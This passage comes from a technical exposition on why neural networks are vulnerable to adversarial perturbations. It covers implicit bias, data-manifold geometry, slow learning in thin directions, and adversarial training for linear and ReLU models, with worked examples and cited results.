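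This result covers only training inputs, and only when there are fewer of them than dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation flipped almost all examples in much larger datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, then proved a version for new inputs and large samples. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster has one label. About $k\ln^2 d$ examples are enough for the trained network to classify new inputs correctly, yet a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$ flips nearly all of them, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. Another network exists that resists perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is far more robust than using the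 trained network.

In both theorems the perturbation is a combination of training inputs or cluster centres, so it lies in the span of the data and is not normal to a flat manifold that contains those points. The theorems show that training can produce an avoidably fragile function between and around clusters, but they do not show that it produces a steep normal derivative. The first-layer weights at a stationary point are also combinations of the training inputs, so they have no component perpendicular to the span of those inputs.

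The theorems also describe the limit of endless training. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that training can approach this limit extremely slowly. For a linear classifier, the distance to the limiting direction falls like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A practical run may therefore stop while its starting weights still affect the result.

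### A different activation, a different bias

The tendency to combine clusters depends on the architecture. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study nearly the same clusters, scaled so that their $K$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. They replace each ReLU unit by

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}} .$$

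For $p=1$ this is the ordinary unit. For larger $p$ and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary unit times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so it responds much less to inputs at a large angle to $w$. A unit therefore gains more by pointing at a single cluster than at the average of many.

Min and Vidal compare two classifiers. The first has ordinary units aligned with the average direction of each class, like the two-unit network above. The second has one unit for each centre and $p\ge2$. Both classify clean inputs well when the dimension is high and the clusters are tight. The shortest successful attack is about $1/\sqrt K$ long on the first and about $\sqrt2/2$ on the second. With 100 clusters, these lengths are $0.1$ and $0.71$, the same fractions of the input's length as in the example with 100 inputs.

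The second classifier is robust because its units output almost nothing when their arguments are small. Suppose we start at a positive centre and move by $\eta$ against every positive centre and towards every negative one. This step has length $10\eta$. The first classifier's output is $1-100\eta$, which reaches zero at a length of $0.1$. With $p=3$, the second's output is $(1-\eta)^3-50\eta^3$, which stays positive along this direction up to a length of about $2.1$.

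These statements concern classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that gradient descent reaches the first classifier when $p=1$ and the second when $p$ is at least 3 but not too large, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. If the conjecture is right, training as such does not favour fragility, which results from combining ReLU units with margin maximization.

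### The gap between ambient and data dimension

Haldar and colleagues bring the margin results closer to the question of extensions, because their data give the network something to learn in the normal directions. An input in cluster $r$ has the form

$$\tilde x=\mathbf{M}x+\zeta^{(r)}+\omega .$$

Here $x$ is a signal of $d$ numbers, drawn close to one of $k$ cluster centres, and the matrix $\mathbf{M}$ maps it into $D$ dimensions without changing distances. All members of a cluster share the random offset $\zeta^{(r)}$, which has variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate, and $\omega$ is small noise. Each cluster lies close to its own flat piece, shifted slightly from the others. The dimension gap is $g=D-d$.

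The offsets are useless as descriptions of the signal, but they differ between clusters and so help to identify the class. A network that maximizes the margin therefore gives them weight. An attacker can then leave the signal alone and alter only the part of the input that imitates an offset. Theorem 4.2 bounds the length of the shortest such off-manifold attack by a constant times

$$\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k\,g\,\tau^2}} .$$

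Under the assumptions, $\tau^2$ can be at most of order $d/D$. If it equals $d/D$ and $d=100$, raising $D$ from 200 to 2,000 lowers the bound on the length of the shortest attack by about 27%, and raising $D$ further would hardly lower it. The corresponding bound on the largest change to any single coordinate falls almost fivefold and tends to zero. A step of fixed length always needs smaller changes per coordinate when it can use more coordinates, so this larger fall is less alarming than it seems. Both are upper bounds, so their fall does not by itself prove that the shortest attack becomes shorter.

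In their simulations, Haldar and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with $d=100$, trained a network at each of several values of $D$, and searched for the attack strength at which accuracy fell to 10%. The required strength followed the trends in the theorem. When they let the attack move in any direction, a growing share of it went off the manifold as $D$ increased. Small starting weights or weight decay helped only slightly. The simulated offsets had a squared length of about 1 or 100, but one of the theorem's conditions requires about 2,900 even with two clusters, so the simulations show these trends in cases that the theorem does not cover.

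They also padded MNIST images with a plain grey border, which adds dimensions but no information. A border of three pixels raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, the attack length needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then levelled off. This is their clearest result, since they measured the ordinary length of the attack and left the digits unchanged. Padded Fashion-MNIST images, which show clothing, gave a similar pattern for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

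They trained networks on photographs of dogs and churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. One standard estimate of the data's dimension stayed near 30, while the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary images, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool. The attack could change each colour value by up to a fixed amount, so with 25 times as many values it could be five times as long. Part of the effect would therefore appear even if the networks were equally steep.

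### What changes under squared loss

The margin results do not transfer directly to regression. With squared loss, a network can fit its targets exactly using finite weights, so the weights need not keep growing. According to Vardi's survey, the margin results extend to other losses with an exponential tail, but the bias is different for other kinds of loss. The theorems of Vardi, Frei, Haldar and their colleagues, and the conjecture of Min and Vidal, all concern logistic or exponential loss.

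Linear regression does produce a similar combination of inputs. When a linear model is trained with squared loss from zero weights on the 100 perpendicular inputs, with targets $1$ and $-1$, gradient descent reaches $w=\sum_iy_ix_i/10{,}000$. This $w$ has length $0.1$, so a step of length 20 can take the output from $1$ to $-1$. The network with a separate unit for each input fits the same targets and is far more stable, but no linear model that fits them can be more stable than this one, because this $w$ is the shortest that fits. The example therefore shows that squared loss can also produce a fragile function, but not that it would do so in a ReLU network, where a stable function is available.

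### Fitting noisy targets

For regression, the most general result concerns noise in the targets. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that each target is $Y=f^*(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the inputs spread over the whole cube $[0,1]^d$. The true function $f^*$ is bounded and has smoothness $\beta$. They judge an estimate $\hat f$ by its adversarial risk

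$$R_r(\hat f,f^*)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le r}\bigl[\hat f(X')-f^*(X)\bigr]^2 ,$$

which is the average squared error after an attacker has moved each new input by up to $r$. Without any requirement to fit the training targets closely, the best possible risk in the worst case is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The first term arises because the true function changes over a distance $r$. The second is the usual error from a finite sample of size $n$.

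Now suppose $\hat f$ interpolates, meaning that it matches every noisy target, or comes within a fixed multiple of $\sigma$. Peng and Yang prove that this adds an error that depends on $nr^d$, which is roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach:

| Training inputs within reach | Added error |
|---|---|
| $nr^d$ close to zero | proportional to $nr^d$ |
| $nr^d$ about 1 or more | does not shrink as $n$ grows |
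| $nr^d$ above a multiple of $\log n$ | grows like $\log(nr^d)$ |

The attacker only has to move the input to the nearby training point with the worst noise, where an interpolating function reproduces that noise. In two dimensions with $r=0.05$, about 79 of 10,000 evenly spread training inputs are within reach, and the largest noise value among them is typically $2.6\sigma$. With a million inputs, about 7,900 are within reach and the largest noise value is typically $3.9\sigma$. More data therefore makes the function less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In the last row of the table, predicting zero everywhere has a lower worst-case risk than any interpolating method. In general, a fit can recover the best rate only if it misses the targets by a margin of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

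In their simulations, the inputs have one dimension. For the target function $x^3-x$ with 80 examples, a local polynomial fit that smooths over the noise had a median risk of $0.072$ without an attack and $0.158$ at $r=0.05$. The risk of an interpolating version, which performs almost as well without an attack, rose from $0.093$ to $0.827$. The risk of the ReLU network with the smallest weights that fits every training example rose from $0.823$ to $2.639$, although its results varied widely between runs. For a second target function, at $r=0.1$, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 lowered the smooth fit's risk from $0.191$ to $0.121$ but raised the interpolating fit's from $1.233$ to $2.246$.

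This theorem applies to every interpolating method, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. It therefore does not describe an implicit bias, since every function that fits the data suffers the damage. The theorem does not assume a data manifold, and the added error disappears when the targets have no noise. The argument about nearby training points would also work for data on $M$, with about $nr^m$ points within reach, but the attacker would then be moving along $M$. Fitting noise can thus make a function fragile on the manifold, but the theorem does not determine the function's derivative normal to it.

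Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars. They split the cars at random into 300 for training and 92 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, continuing training from 30 to 1,000 passes through the data raised the median test error from $0.595$ to $0.681$. Under an attack that could change each input by up to $0.1$, the same extra training raised the error from $1.313$ to $3.042$. Heavy cars tend to have powerful engines, so these inputs lie close to a curve in the plane, and the experiment does not separate the increase in error along that curve from the increase away from it.

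## Whether thin or curved data settle the choice

The cars in Peng and Yang's last experiment lie close to a curve in the plane of weight and horsepower, but not exactly on it. Most of the results so far assume that the inputs lie exactly on a flat surface, where the training error does not depend on the normal weights. If the inputs spread slightly in the normal directions, or if the surface bends, the error of a linear model usually depends on every weight and has a single minimizer. In principle, this settles the choice of extension, but it still matters where the minimizer lies and whether training reaches it.

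### The minimizer becomes unique

He and colleagues study thin data in two dimensions. The inputs are $(x_i,\sigma y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a standard Gaussian random number independent of $x_i$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the data normal to $M$. The target $g_i=g(x_i)$ depends only on the position along $M$, so the constant-normal extension is correct by construction. The linear model predicts $w_xx_i+w_y\sigma y_i$. If $\langle\cdot\rangle$ is the average over the $N$ examples, setting the derivatives of the mean squared error to zero gives

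$$w_x\langle x^2\rangle+\sigma w_y\langle xy\rangle=\langle gx\rangle,\qquad w_x\langle xy\rangle+\sigma w_y\langle y^2\rangle=\langle gy\rangle .$$

We can solve these for the normal weight whenever $\sigma>0$ and the inputs do not all lie on one line through the origin:

$$w_y=\frac1\sigma\cdot\frac{\langle gy\rangle\langle x^2\rangle-\langle gx\rangle\langle xy\rangle}{\langle x^2\rangle\langle y^2\rangle-\langle xy\rangle^2}.$$

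In an infinite sample, $\langle xy\rangle$ and $\langle gy\rangle$ would be zero because $y$ is independent of $x$. In a sample of size $N$ they are of order $1/\sqrt N$, so $w_y$ is of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$. With $\sigma=0.01$, $w_y$ is of order 1 at $N=10{,}000$ and 0.1 at $N=1{,}000{,}000$.

The error comes from the remainder $r$ in $g(x)=\beta x+r(x)$, where $\beta x$ is the best linear fit on $M$. The term $\beta x$ cancels from the numerator, which leaves $w_y\approx\langle ry\rangle/\sigma$. The model cannot reproduce $r$ from $x$, so it uses whatever chance correlation $r$ has with the normal coordinate. That coordinate is tiny, so even a weak correlation produces a large weight. The typical size of $w_y$ is $s/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square size of $r$. Corollary 2.1 of He and colleagues gives the corresponding bound, a constant times $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt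 N)$, if the target differs from a linear function by at most $\delta$.

STRIP has no remainder, so any thickness is enough to settle the choice. If we move its inputs to $(1,\,0.01)$ and $(-1,\,0.01)$, the only perfect fit is $a=2$, $b=0$. But $b$ is sensitive to small changes in the targets. If we also change the first target from $2$ to $2.01$, the only perfect fit has $b=0.5$.

The normal derivative can therefore be large even when the minimizer is unique. It also depends on which examples are in the sample, so two training sets from the same source can give normal weights of opposite sign. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal the problem, because its inputs come from the same thin distribution and have normal coordinates of size about $\sigma$. The normal weight therefore adds only about $s^2/N$ to the mean squared error on the test set. For the target $\pi\sin(\pi x)$ with $x$ spread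 evenly over $[-1,1]$, $s$ is about $1.39$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the normal weight is typically $1.4$ and adds about $0.0002$ to a test error of $1.9$, but it shifts the prediction by $0.7$ at a distance of $0.5$ from $M$.

He et al. prove the same scaling for any number of tangent and normal dimensions and for deep linear networks (Theorem 2.1), and they observe it in networks of two, four and six layers trained by SGD. The constant in the theorem depends on the distribution of the noise. If the data spread equally in many independent normal directions, each direction contributes a chance correlation, so the length of the normal weight vector grows with the square root of the number of directions. With 734 normal directions, the vector is about 27 times as long as with one.

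### Gradient descent learns the normal weight slowly

In a large sample, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between $w_x$ and its final value by $1-2\eta\langle x^2\rangle$, and the corresponding distance for $w_y$ by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$. Training diverges along the tangent direction when $\eta$ exceeds $1/\langle x^2\rangle$, which limits the step size. The normal weight $w_y$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ steps to converge.

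The table continues the example with the target $\pi\sin(\pi x)$ and a step size of $0.5$. The error in the tangent weight shrinks by a third at every step.

| Spread $\sigma$ | Typical final $w_y$, $N=10{,}000$ | Typical final $w_y$, $N=1{,}000{,}000$ | Steps for $w_y$ to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 1.4 | 4.6 million |

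Until the number of steps approaches $1/(2\eta\sigma^2)$, thin data act almost like flat data, on which training leaves the normal weights unchanged, so the explanation based on initialization still holds approximately. For the same reason, the large normal gradients that *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* proves for flat data could persist in thin data.

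He and colleagues prove that the $1/\sigma^2$ scaling also holds near the solution for deep linear networks. In their simulations with two tangent dimensions and one normal dimension, the time for the normal weight to come within $10^{-6}$ of its final value grew as $1/\sigma^2$.

Depth can cause a further delay. In one simulation of a ten-layer linear network with $\sigma=0.05$, the overall weights started at $(-2,\,1)$, drifted towards zero and stayed near it for about 60,000 iterations, because each layer's gradient contains the product of the other layers, which is tiny there. After the weights left this region, $w_x$ converged quickly, but $w_y$ took much longer. A six-layer network trained by SGD from ordinary random weights showed no obvious stall near zero, but its normal weights still converged slowly.

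He and colleagues suggest that small batches can make the normal weights move faster, because the relevant rate for a small sample can be of order $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. In a one-layer linear model, small batches cannot help on average, because the random batch gradients average to the full gradient. The average normal weight therefore moves at the same speed as in full-batch training.

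Slow convergence is sometimes useful. In the bottom row of the table, the minimizer for 10,000 examples has a normal weight of about 14, but training that starts from zero and stops after 46,000 steps reaches only about $0.6$. He and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping when $\sigma\sqrt N$ is small and the target is far from linear. When $\sigma\sqrt N$ is large and the target is nearly linear, the final weight is small, and stopping early would preserve more of the random start.

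### ReLU networks benefit less from extra data

A ReLU network can fit a curved target along $M$, so the argument about the linear remainder does not carry over directly. He and colleagues measured the effect of thickness by experiment, using three tangent dimensions in their main setting. They trained networks on inputs with Gaussian noise in the normal directions, then recorded the mean squared change in output when they moved inputs off $M$ by random amounts. The change fell roughly as

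$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2N^{\beta}} .$$

For a linear model $\beta$ is 1, but for the ReLU networks it was between $0.33$ and $0.46$, averaging $0.37$, $0.40$ and $0.43$ for networks of two, four and six layers. It hardly depended on the number of normal dimensions, which ranged from 1 to 10. With $\beta=0.4$, reducing the mean squared change tenfold requires about 300 times as much data, compared with ten times as much for a linear model.

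These exponents are fitted to simulations and have not been proved. The paper's basic setting fixes the number of passes through the data at 100. If the runs with different $N$ used that setting, a larger training set also meant more training steps, so the fitted exponent reflects both a better minimizer and training that gets closer to it.

### Adding noise on purpose

If thickness helps, we can create it. Take a training input $x$ on $M$, move it a random distance of up to $\sigma$ in a normal direction, and keep its target. As long as $\sigma$ is less than the reach of $M$, the closest point of $M$ to the moved input is still $x$. He and colleagues point out that the training loss then becomes an estimate of

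$$\frac12\int_{T_\sigma}\bigl(f(x)-\bar g(x)\bigr)^2\rho_\sigma(x)\,dx ,$$

where $T_\sigma$ is the tube of radius $\sigma$ around $M$, $\rho_\sigma$ is the density of the moved inputs, and $\bar g$ is the constant-normal extension of the target. Adding noise is thus a way to train on the constant-normal extension without having to compute it.

On CIRCLE, the noise changes the radius and leaves the angle alone. Trained from zero weights on clean data, the model with features $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $x_1\lVert x\rVert^2$ reached $\tfrac12x_1(1+\lVert x\rVert^2)$, whose normal derivative at $(1,0)$ is $2$. With a little radial noise and many examples, the best fit is close to $\tfrac12x_1(3-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, whose normal derivative there is $0$. The method works only if the model can represent something close to $\bar g$. A model with only the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ would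 still return a function close to $x_1$, however much data we added.

In practice we rarely know the normal directions, so we have to add noise to every coordinate. Part of this noise moves inputs along $M$, where the old target is no longer right. The error in the target is about $\sigma$ times the slope, which adds a term of order $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error on $M$, while the change in output off $M$ shrinks as $1/(\sigma^2N^\beta)$. He and colleagues call this the trade-off between accuracy and stability. If we set all the constants to 1, the sum of the two terms is smallest at $\sigma=N^{-\beta/4}$. With 10,000 examples this is $0.1$ for a linear model and about $0.4$ for a ReLU network with $\beta=0.4$. The network needs much larger noise because its stability improves more slowly with more data.

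We can calculate both sides of the trade-off on CIRCLE. With unlimited noisy copies and a flexible model, the fit at each point approaches the average target of the copies that land there. For Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ in both coordinates, the prediction at $(1,0)$ is $0.95$ instead of $1$, and the normal derivative is only about $0.05$. The same noise would shrink a target with ten cycles around the circle to about 1% of its size.

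Curvature also limits how much noise can be added to the inputs. On the circle, the point $(1,0)$ has target $1$ and $(-1,0)$ has target $-1$, but a displacement of length 1 can move either point to the centre. The training set can then contain nearly identical inputs with conflicting targets. The 20-petal curve has a reach of at most $0.00125$, so even very small displacements in its tightest bends can cause such conflicts. He and colleagues warn that too much noise makes the optimization ill-conditioned on a curved manifold, and suggest adapting the noise to the manifold's geometry where it is known.

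### What curvature determines

A bent manifold leaves its own tangent plane, so its inputs vary in a normal direction even without noise. Liu, He and Tsai (2023), in *Linear Regression on Manifold Structured Data*, ask when this is enough to make linear regression unique. Their simplest example is the parabola $y=\kappa x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly over a short interval $[-L,L]$. The model is $w_xx+w_yy+b$, and the target $g$ is a smooth function on the whole plane. For any $\kappa\ne0$ the fit is unique, and its normal weight is

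$$w_y\approx\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}+\frac{1}{2\kappa}\,\frac{\partial^2g}{\partial x^2},$$

with the derivatives taken at the origin. The first term is the true normal derivative. The second arises because the target itself bends along $x$. Its curved part, $\tfrac12\frac{\partial^2g}{\partial x^2}x^2$, has the same shape as $\kappa x^2$, so the regression reproduces it with the coordinate $y$. The flatter the parabola, the larger the weight this takes.

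Liu and colleagues tested the formula on $g=2x^2+2y^2+6xy+3x+4y+10$, with 1,000 inputs and $L=0.1$. The true normal derivative at the origin is $4$, but the formula gives $6$ for $\kappa=1$ and $24$ for $\kappa=0.1$. The simulated regression also gave $24$ for $\kappa=0.1$. At the point $(0,\,0.1)$, just off the curve, the model with $\kappa=0.1$ predicts about $12.4$, while the true value is $10.42$. At $\kappa=0$, the normal weight becomes arbitrary.

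For a surface with one normal direction, such as an ordinary surface in space, a bend in a single tangent direction is enough for uniqueness. If the surface is $y=\sum_i\kappa_ix_i^2$, the second term becomes

$$\frac12\;\frac{\sum_i\kappa_i\,\partial^2g/\partial x_i^2}{\sum_i\kappa_i^2} .$$

A strong bend in one direction therefore keeps the weight moderate even if the bends in other directions are weak. If both second derivatives equal $4$, bends of $1$ and $0.1$ together add about $2.2$ to the true normal derivative, whereas a bend of $0.1$ alone adds $20$.

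The fit is not unique if the manifold is flat in even one normal direction, as it usually is in high dimensions. A unit circle in 784 dimensions bends within its own plane and is flat in the other 782 directions. Its reach is 1, so a finite reach does not guarantee a unique regression.

Liu and colleagues examined 1,032 MNIST images of the digit 2. They used a linear function with random weights to compute a target from each image's pixels, then fitted the targets by linear regression. The predictions were correct to within $6.5\times10^{-12}$, but the fitted weights differed from the true ones. When they changed every weight smaller than $10^{-8}$ to $0.18$, the error stayed the same. The images effectively lie in a subspace of 534 dimensions, which leaves 250 flat directions. After they projected the images onto this subspace, the regression recovered the right weights.

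They then bent the projected images into the 250 flat directions, using random quadratic functions multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. They fitted a linear model to a quadratic target and measured its error on the bent images and on images moved by $0.1$ along each of the 250 directions.

| Bending $\alpha$ | Length of the weight vector | Error on the data | Error off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
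| $10^{-8}$ | 92 | 463 | 2,580 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 7,679 | 463 | 10,073 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 767,852 | 463 | 1,269,869 |

The error on the data is the same in every row, while the error off the data grows almost 500-fold. A nearly flat manifold is therefore worse for an exact least-squares fit than a perfectly flat one. On flat data, the software returns the minimum-norm solution, which gives zero weight to directions in which the data don't vary. A slight bend makes the data vary slightly in those directions, and the exact fit then depends heavily on them.

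Noise can suppress this effect. If the inputs are $(x,\,\kappa x^2+\sigma y)$ with Gaussian $y$, and the targets are the true values of $g$ at these noisy inputs, Liu and colleagues find

$$w_y\approx\frac{\partial g}{\partial y}+\frac12\;\frac{\kappa L^4}{\kappa^2L^4+\tfrac{45}{4}\sigma^2}\;\frac{\partial^2g}{\partial x^2} .$$

In the example with $\kappa=0.1$, adding noise of $\sigma=0.002$ to the inputs and measuring new targets there lowers the weight from $24$ to $4.43$, close to the true normal derivative of $4$. If we kept the old targets, as when adding noise to an existing training set, the same regression would give about $0.52$, and more noise would bring the weight towards zero, which corresponds to the constant-normal extension.

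These results matter for neural networks because a ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces. But the manifold is almost flat within a short piece. On the parabola with $\kappa=0.1$ and $L=0.1$, the normal coordinate has a spread of only $0.0003$, so at a step size of $0.5$ a linear model would need about 50 million steps to learn the normal weight. Also, with a richer model, more than one function can fit the data. On CIRCLE, $x_1$ is the only linear function that fits, but after adding the features $1$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the model can fit the data with any function of the form $x_1+c(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$.

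### Whether longer training makes networks robust

If networks learn slowly in thin directions, where the data vary little, some of their fragility might come from unfinished training. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) make this argument for classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They expect a fully converged network to have a large margin and therefore to resist small attacks, at least when the data have no useless dimensions. In practice, removing such dimensions does not make networks robust. They attribute this to training reaching nearly perfect accuracy long before it converges in the thin directions.

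Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with birds and insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the examples, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To separate all of them, the classifier also needs a low-variance feature, such as the presence of a beak. They call high-variance features on-manifold and low-variance features off-manifold, even when the low-variance features carry information about the class.

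Suppose one class lies on the line $y=0.1$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $3$, and the other lies on $y=-0.1$ with $x$ between $-3$ and $1$. The classes overlap in $x$, so only $y$ separates them fully. A boundary $w_xx+w_yy=0$ classifies every input correctly when $w_y$ exceeds $10w_x$. At $w_y=10.5w_x$, the nearest inputs are $0.005$ from the boundary, while the best boundary, $y=0$, is $0.1$ from every input. Continued training can therefore make the classifier up to 20 times more robust after its accuracy has reached 100%. The robust solution here relies entirely on the normal coordinate, $y$, whereas in the regression problem of He and colleagues it ignores the normal coordinate.

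For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues derive that the on-manifold weights converge in a time that does not depend on the feature variances, while the off-manifold weights take a time that grows as $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$. Here $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the within-class spreads of the on-manifold and off-manifold features. They also find that training quickly brings the loss down to a threshold of order $\nu\log2$ and then reduces it slowly, where $\nu$ measures how much the classes overlap in the on-manifold features. A classifier that uses only these features cannot separate the inputs in the overlap, so it does best by giving each class a probability of one half, which gives a loss of $\log2$ per input. If $\nu$ is $0.01$, the threshold is about $0.007$, and training may look finished there.

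The stated rate is too slow for some features. In the example with two lines, $y$ does not vary within a class, so the formula gives an infinite learning time. But the speed of learning depends on the mean square of the whole coordinate, which includes the difference between the class averages. At the start of training, the curvature of the loss is about 230 times smaller for $w_y$ than for $w_x$, so learning $w_y$ takes a long but finite time. If we recorded the presence of a beak as $1$ or $-1$, a network would learn it quickly. The argument therefore applies to features that are small in absolute terms, such as faint patterns in an image.

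Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, ten times each. They compared Adam with a version that adds KFAC, an approximation to Newton's method that takes less computation. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature of the loss, so it takes longer steps in flat directions. They tested the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

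The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes, and ordinary test accuracy then stayed near 100% on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy under attack kept rising throughout training, and rose faster with KFAC. At $\epsilon=0.3$, the networks trained with KFAC reached about 80% on MNIST, compared with an earlier result of 3.5% that Haldar and colleagues cite for ordinary training, and about 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with Adam alone gave about 60% accuracy under attack at $\epsilon=8/255$, compared with the 0% they cite for ordinary training and 47% for a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

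Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found a similar pattern and named it delayed robustness. They trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with PGD during training. Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary accuracy after 200,000. The delay appeared with and without weight decay. They explain the delay differently. They measured how densely the borders between a network's linear pieces are packed around the data. Late in training, these borders moved away from the training inputs and gathered near the decision boundary, so the function became closer to linear around the data.

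In both studies, robustness did not improve in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread in the current batch. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a different implicit bias, towards equal margins for all examples instead of the largest possible margin. Many practical networks use batch normalization, so longer training may not make them more robust.

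It is surprising that ordinary training beats training designed for robustness, and PGD can overestimate robustness in networks trained for this long. As a network's outputs grow, its loss on a correctly classified input can become so small that the gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, and still found delayed robustness. On MNIST it used $\epsilon=0.03$, a tenth of the largest value Haldar and colleagues tested, so its result makes the effect credible for small attacks but does not confirm the high accuracies at $\epsilon=0.3$. None of these experiments separates attacks normal to the data from attacks along them, so they do not directly show that slow learning in thin directions causes the delayed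 robustness.

The premise that full convergence brings robustness is also doubtful. Vardi and colleagues proved that some ReLU networks become non-robust as training time goes to infinity, even though robust networks exist. Responding to related work, Haldar and colleagues argue that its attacks are comparable in size to the signal, so a person would notice them. They expect robustness only to much smaller changes. This answers part of the objection, but their theorems cover only linear models, to which the objection does not apply.

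In regression, full convergence can make matters worse. Newton's method reaches the least-squares solution of a linear model in a single step. For the target $\pi\sin(\pi x)$ with $\sigma=0.001$ and 10,000 examples, that step takes the normal weight to about 14, a value gradient descent would approach only after millions of steps. Similarly, Peng and Yang cite a 2021 result that the unpenalized minimum-norm fit has a higher adversarial risk than penalized fits.

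Whether learning a thin direction helps depends on what that direction contains. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, either those with the least energy or those with the highest frequencies. Networks trained on the reduced images classified the original test images almost as well as before, so many thin directions in images contain little that a classifier needs. In their linear regression model, the adversarial risk of a perfect fit is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ for attacks of length up to $\epsilon$, so weight on such a direction only adds risk. Differences in what the thin directions contained may explain why speeding up small gradients improved robustness for Haldar and colleagues, while the adaptive methods that Ma and colleagues tested reduced it.

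Haldar and colleagues also use the variance argument to explain why training on attacked inputs works. This training spreads the inputs over a distance $\epsilon$ in every direction, including the thin ones, so the off-manifold weights converge faster.

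## How adversarial training constrains the function near the data

Adding random noise to the inputs trains a function on typical points near each example. Adversarial training uses the worst point instead. It fixes a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ and minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\bigl(f(x_i+\delta_i)-g_i\bigr)^2 .$$

To evaluate the inner maximum, we hold the function fixed and search the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_i$ for the input with the largest error, still measured against the target $g_i$. We then change the weights to reduce the error at that input, and repeat both steps with the new function.

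The maximum is small only if $f$ is close to $g_i$ throughout the ball, so each example constrains $f$ on a whole ball instead of at a point. If the examples cover $M$ densely, the balls fill the tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around $M$. This tube extends in the normal directions, so the adversarial loss, unlike the ordinary training error, depends on the values of $f$ off $M$. With fewer examples, the balls leave parts of the tube near its edge uncovered. For example, if neighbouring examples on a nearly straight curve are $0.1$ apart and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the balls reach only $0.087$ from the curve halfway between two examples.

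On CIRCLE, functions with the same ordinary error can have very different adversarial losses. The table assumes data all around the circle and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Function | Ordinary error | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ | 0 | 0.0053 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.0100 |
| $x_1+10(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ | 0 | 4.4 |

The constant-normal extension $x_1/\lVert x\rVert$ has the lowest loss of the three because an attacker can change its output only by changing the input's angle. The outputs of the other two also depend on the radius.

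### A closed form for linear regression

For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, we can solve the inner problem exactly. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w\cdot\delta$, which can take any value between $-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ and $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. The attacker picks the end of this range that adds to the existing error, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\bigl(w\cdot(x+\delta)-g\bigr)^2=\bigl(|w\cdot x-g|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\bigr)^2 .$$

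In STRIP both examples have an error of size $|a-2|$, and the adversarial loss is

$$\Bigl(|a-2|+\varepsilon\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\Bigr)^2 .$$

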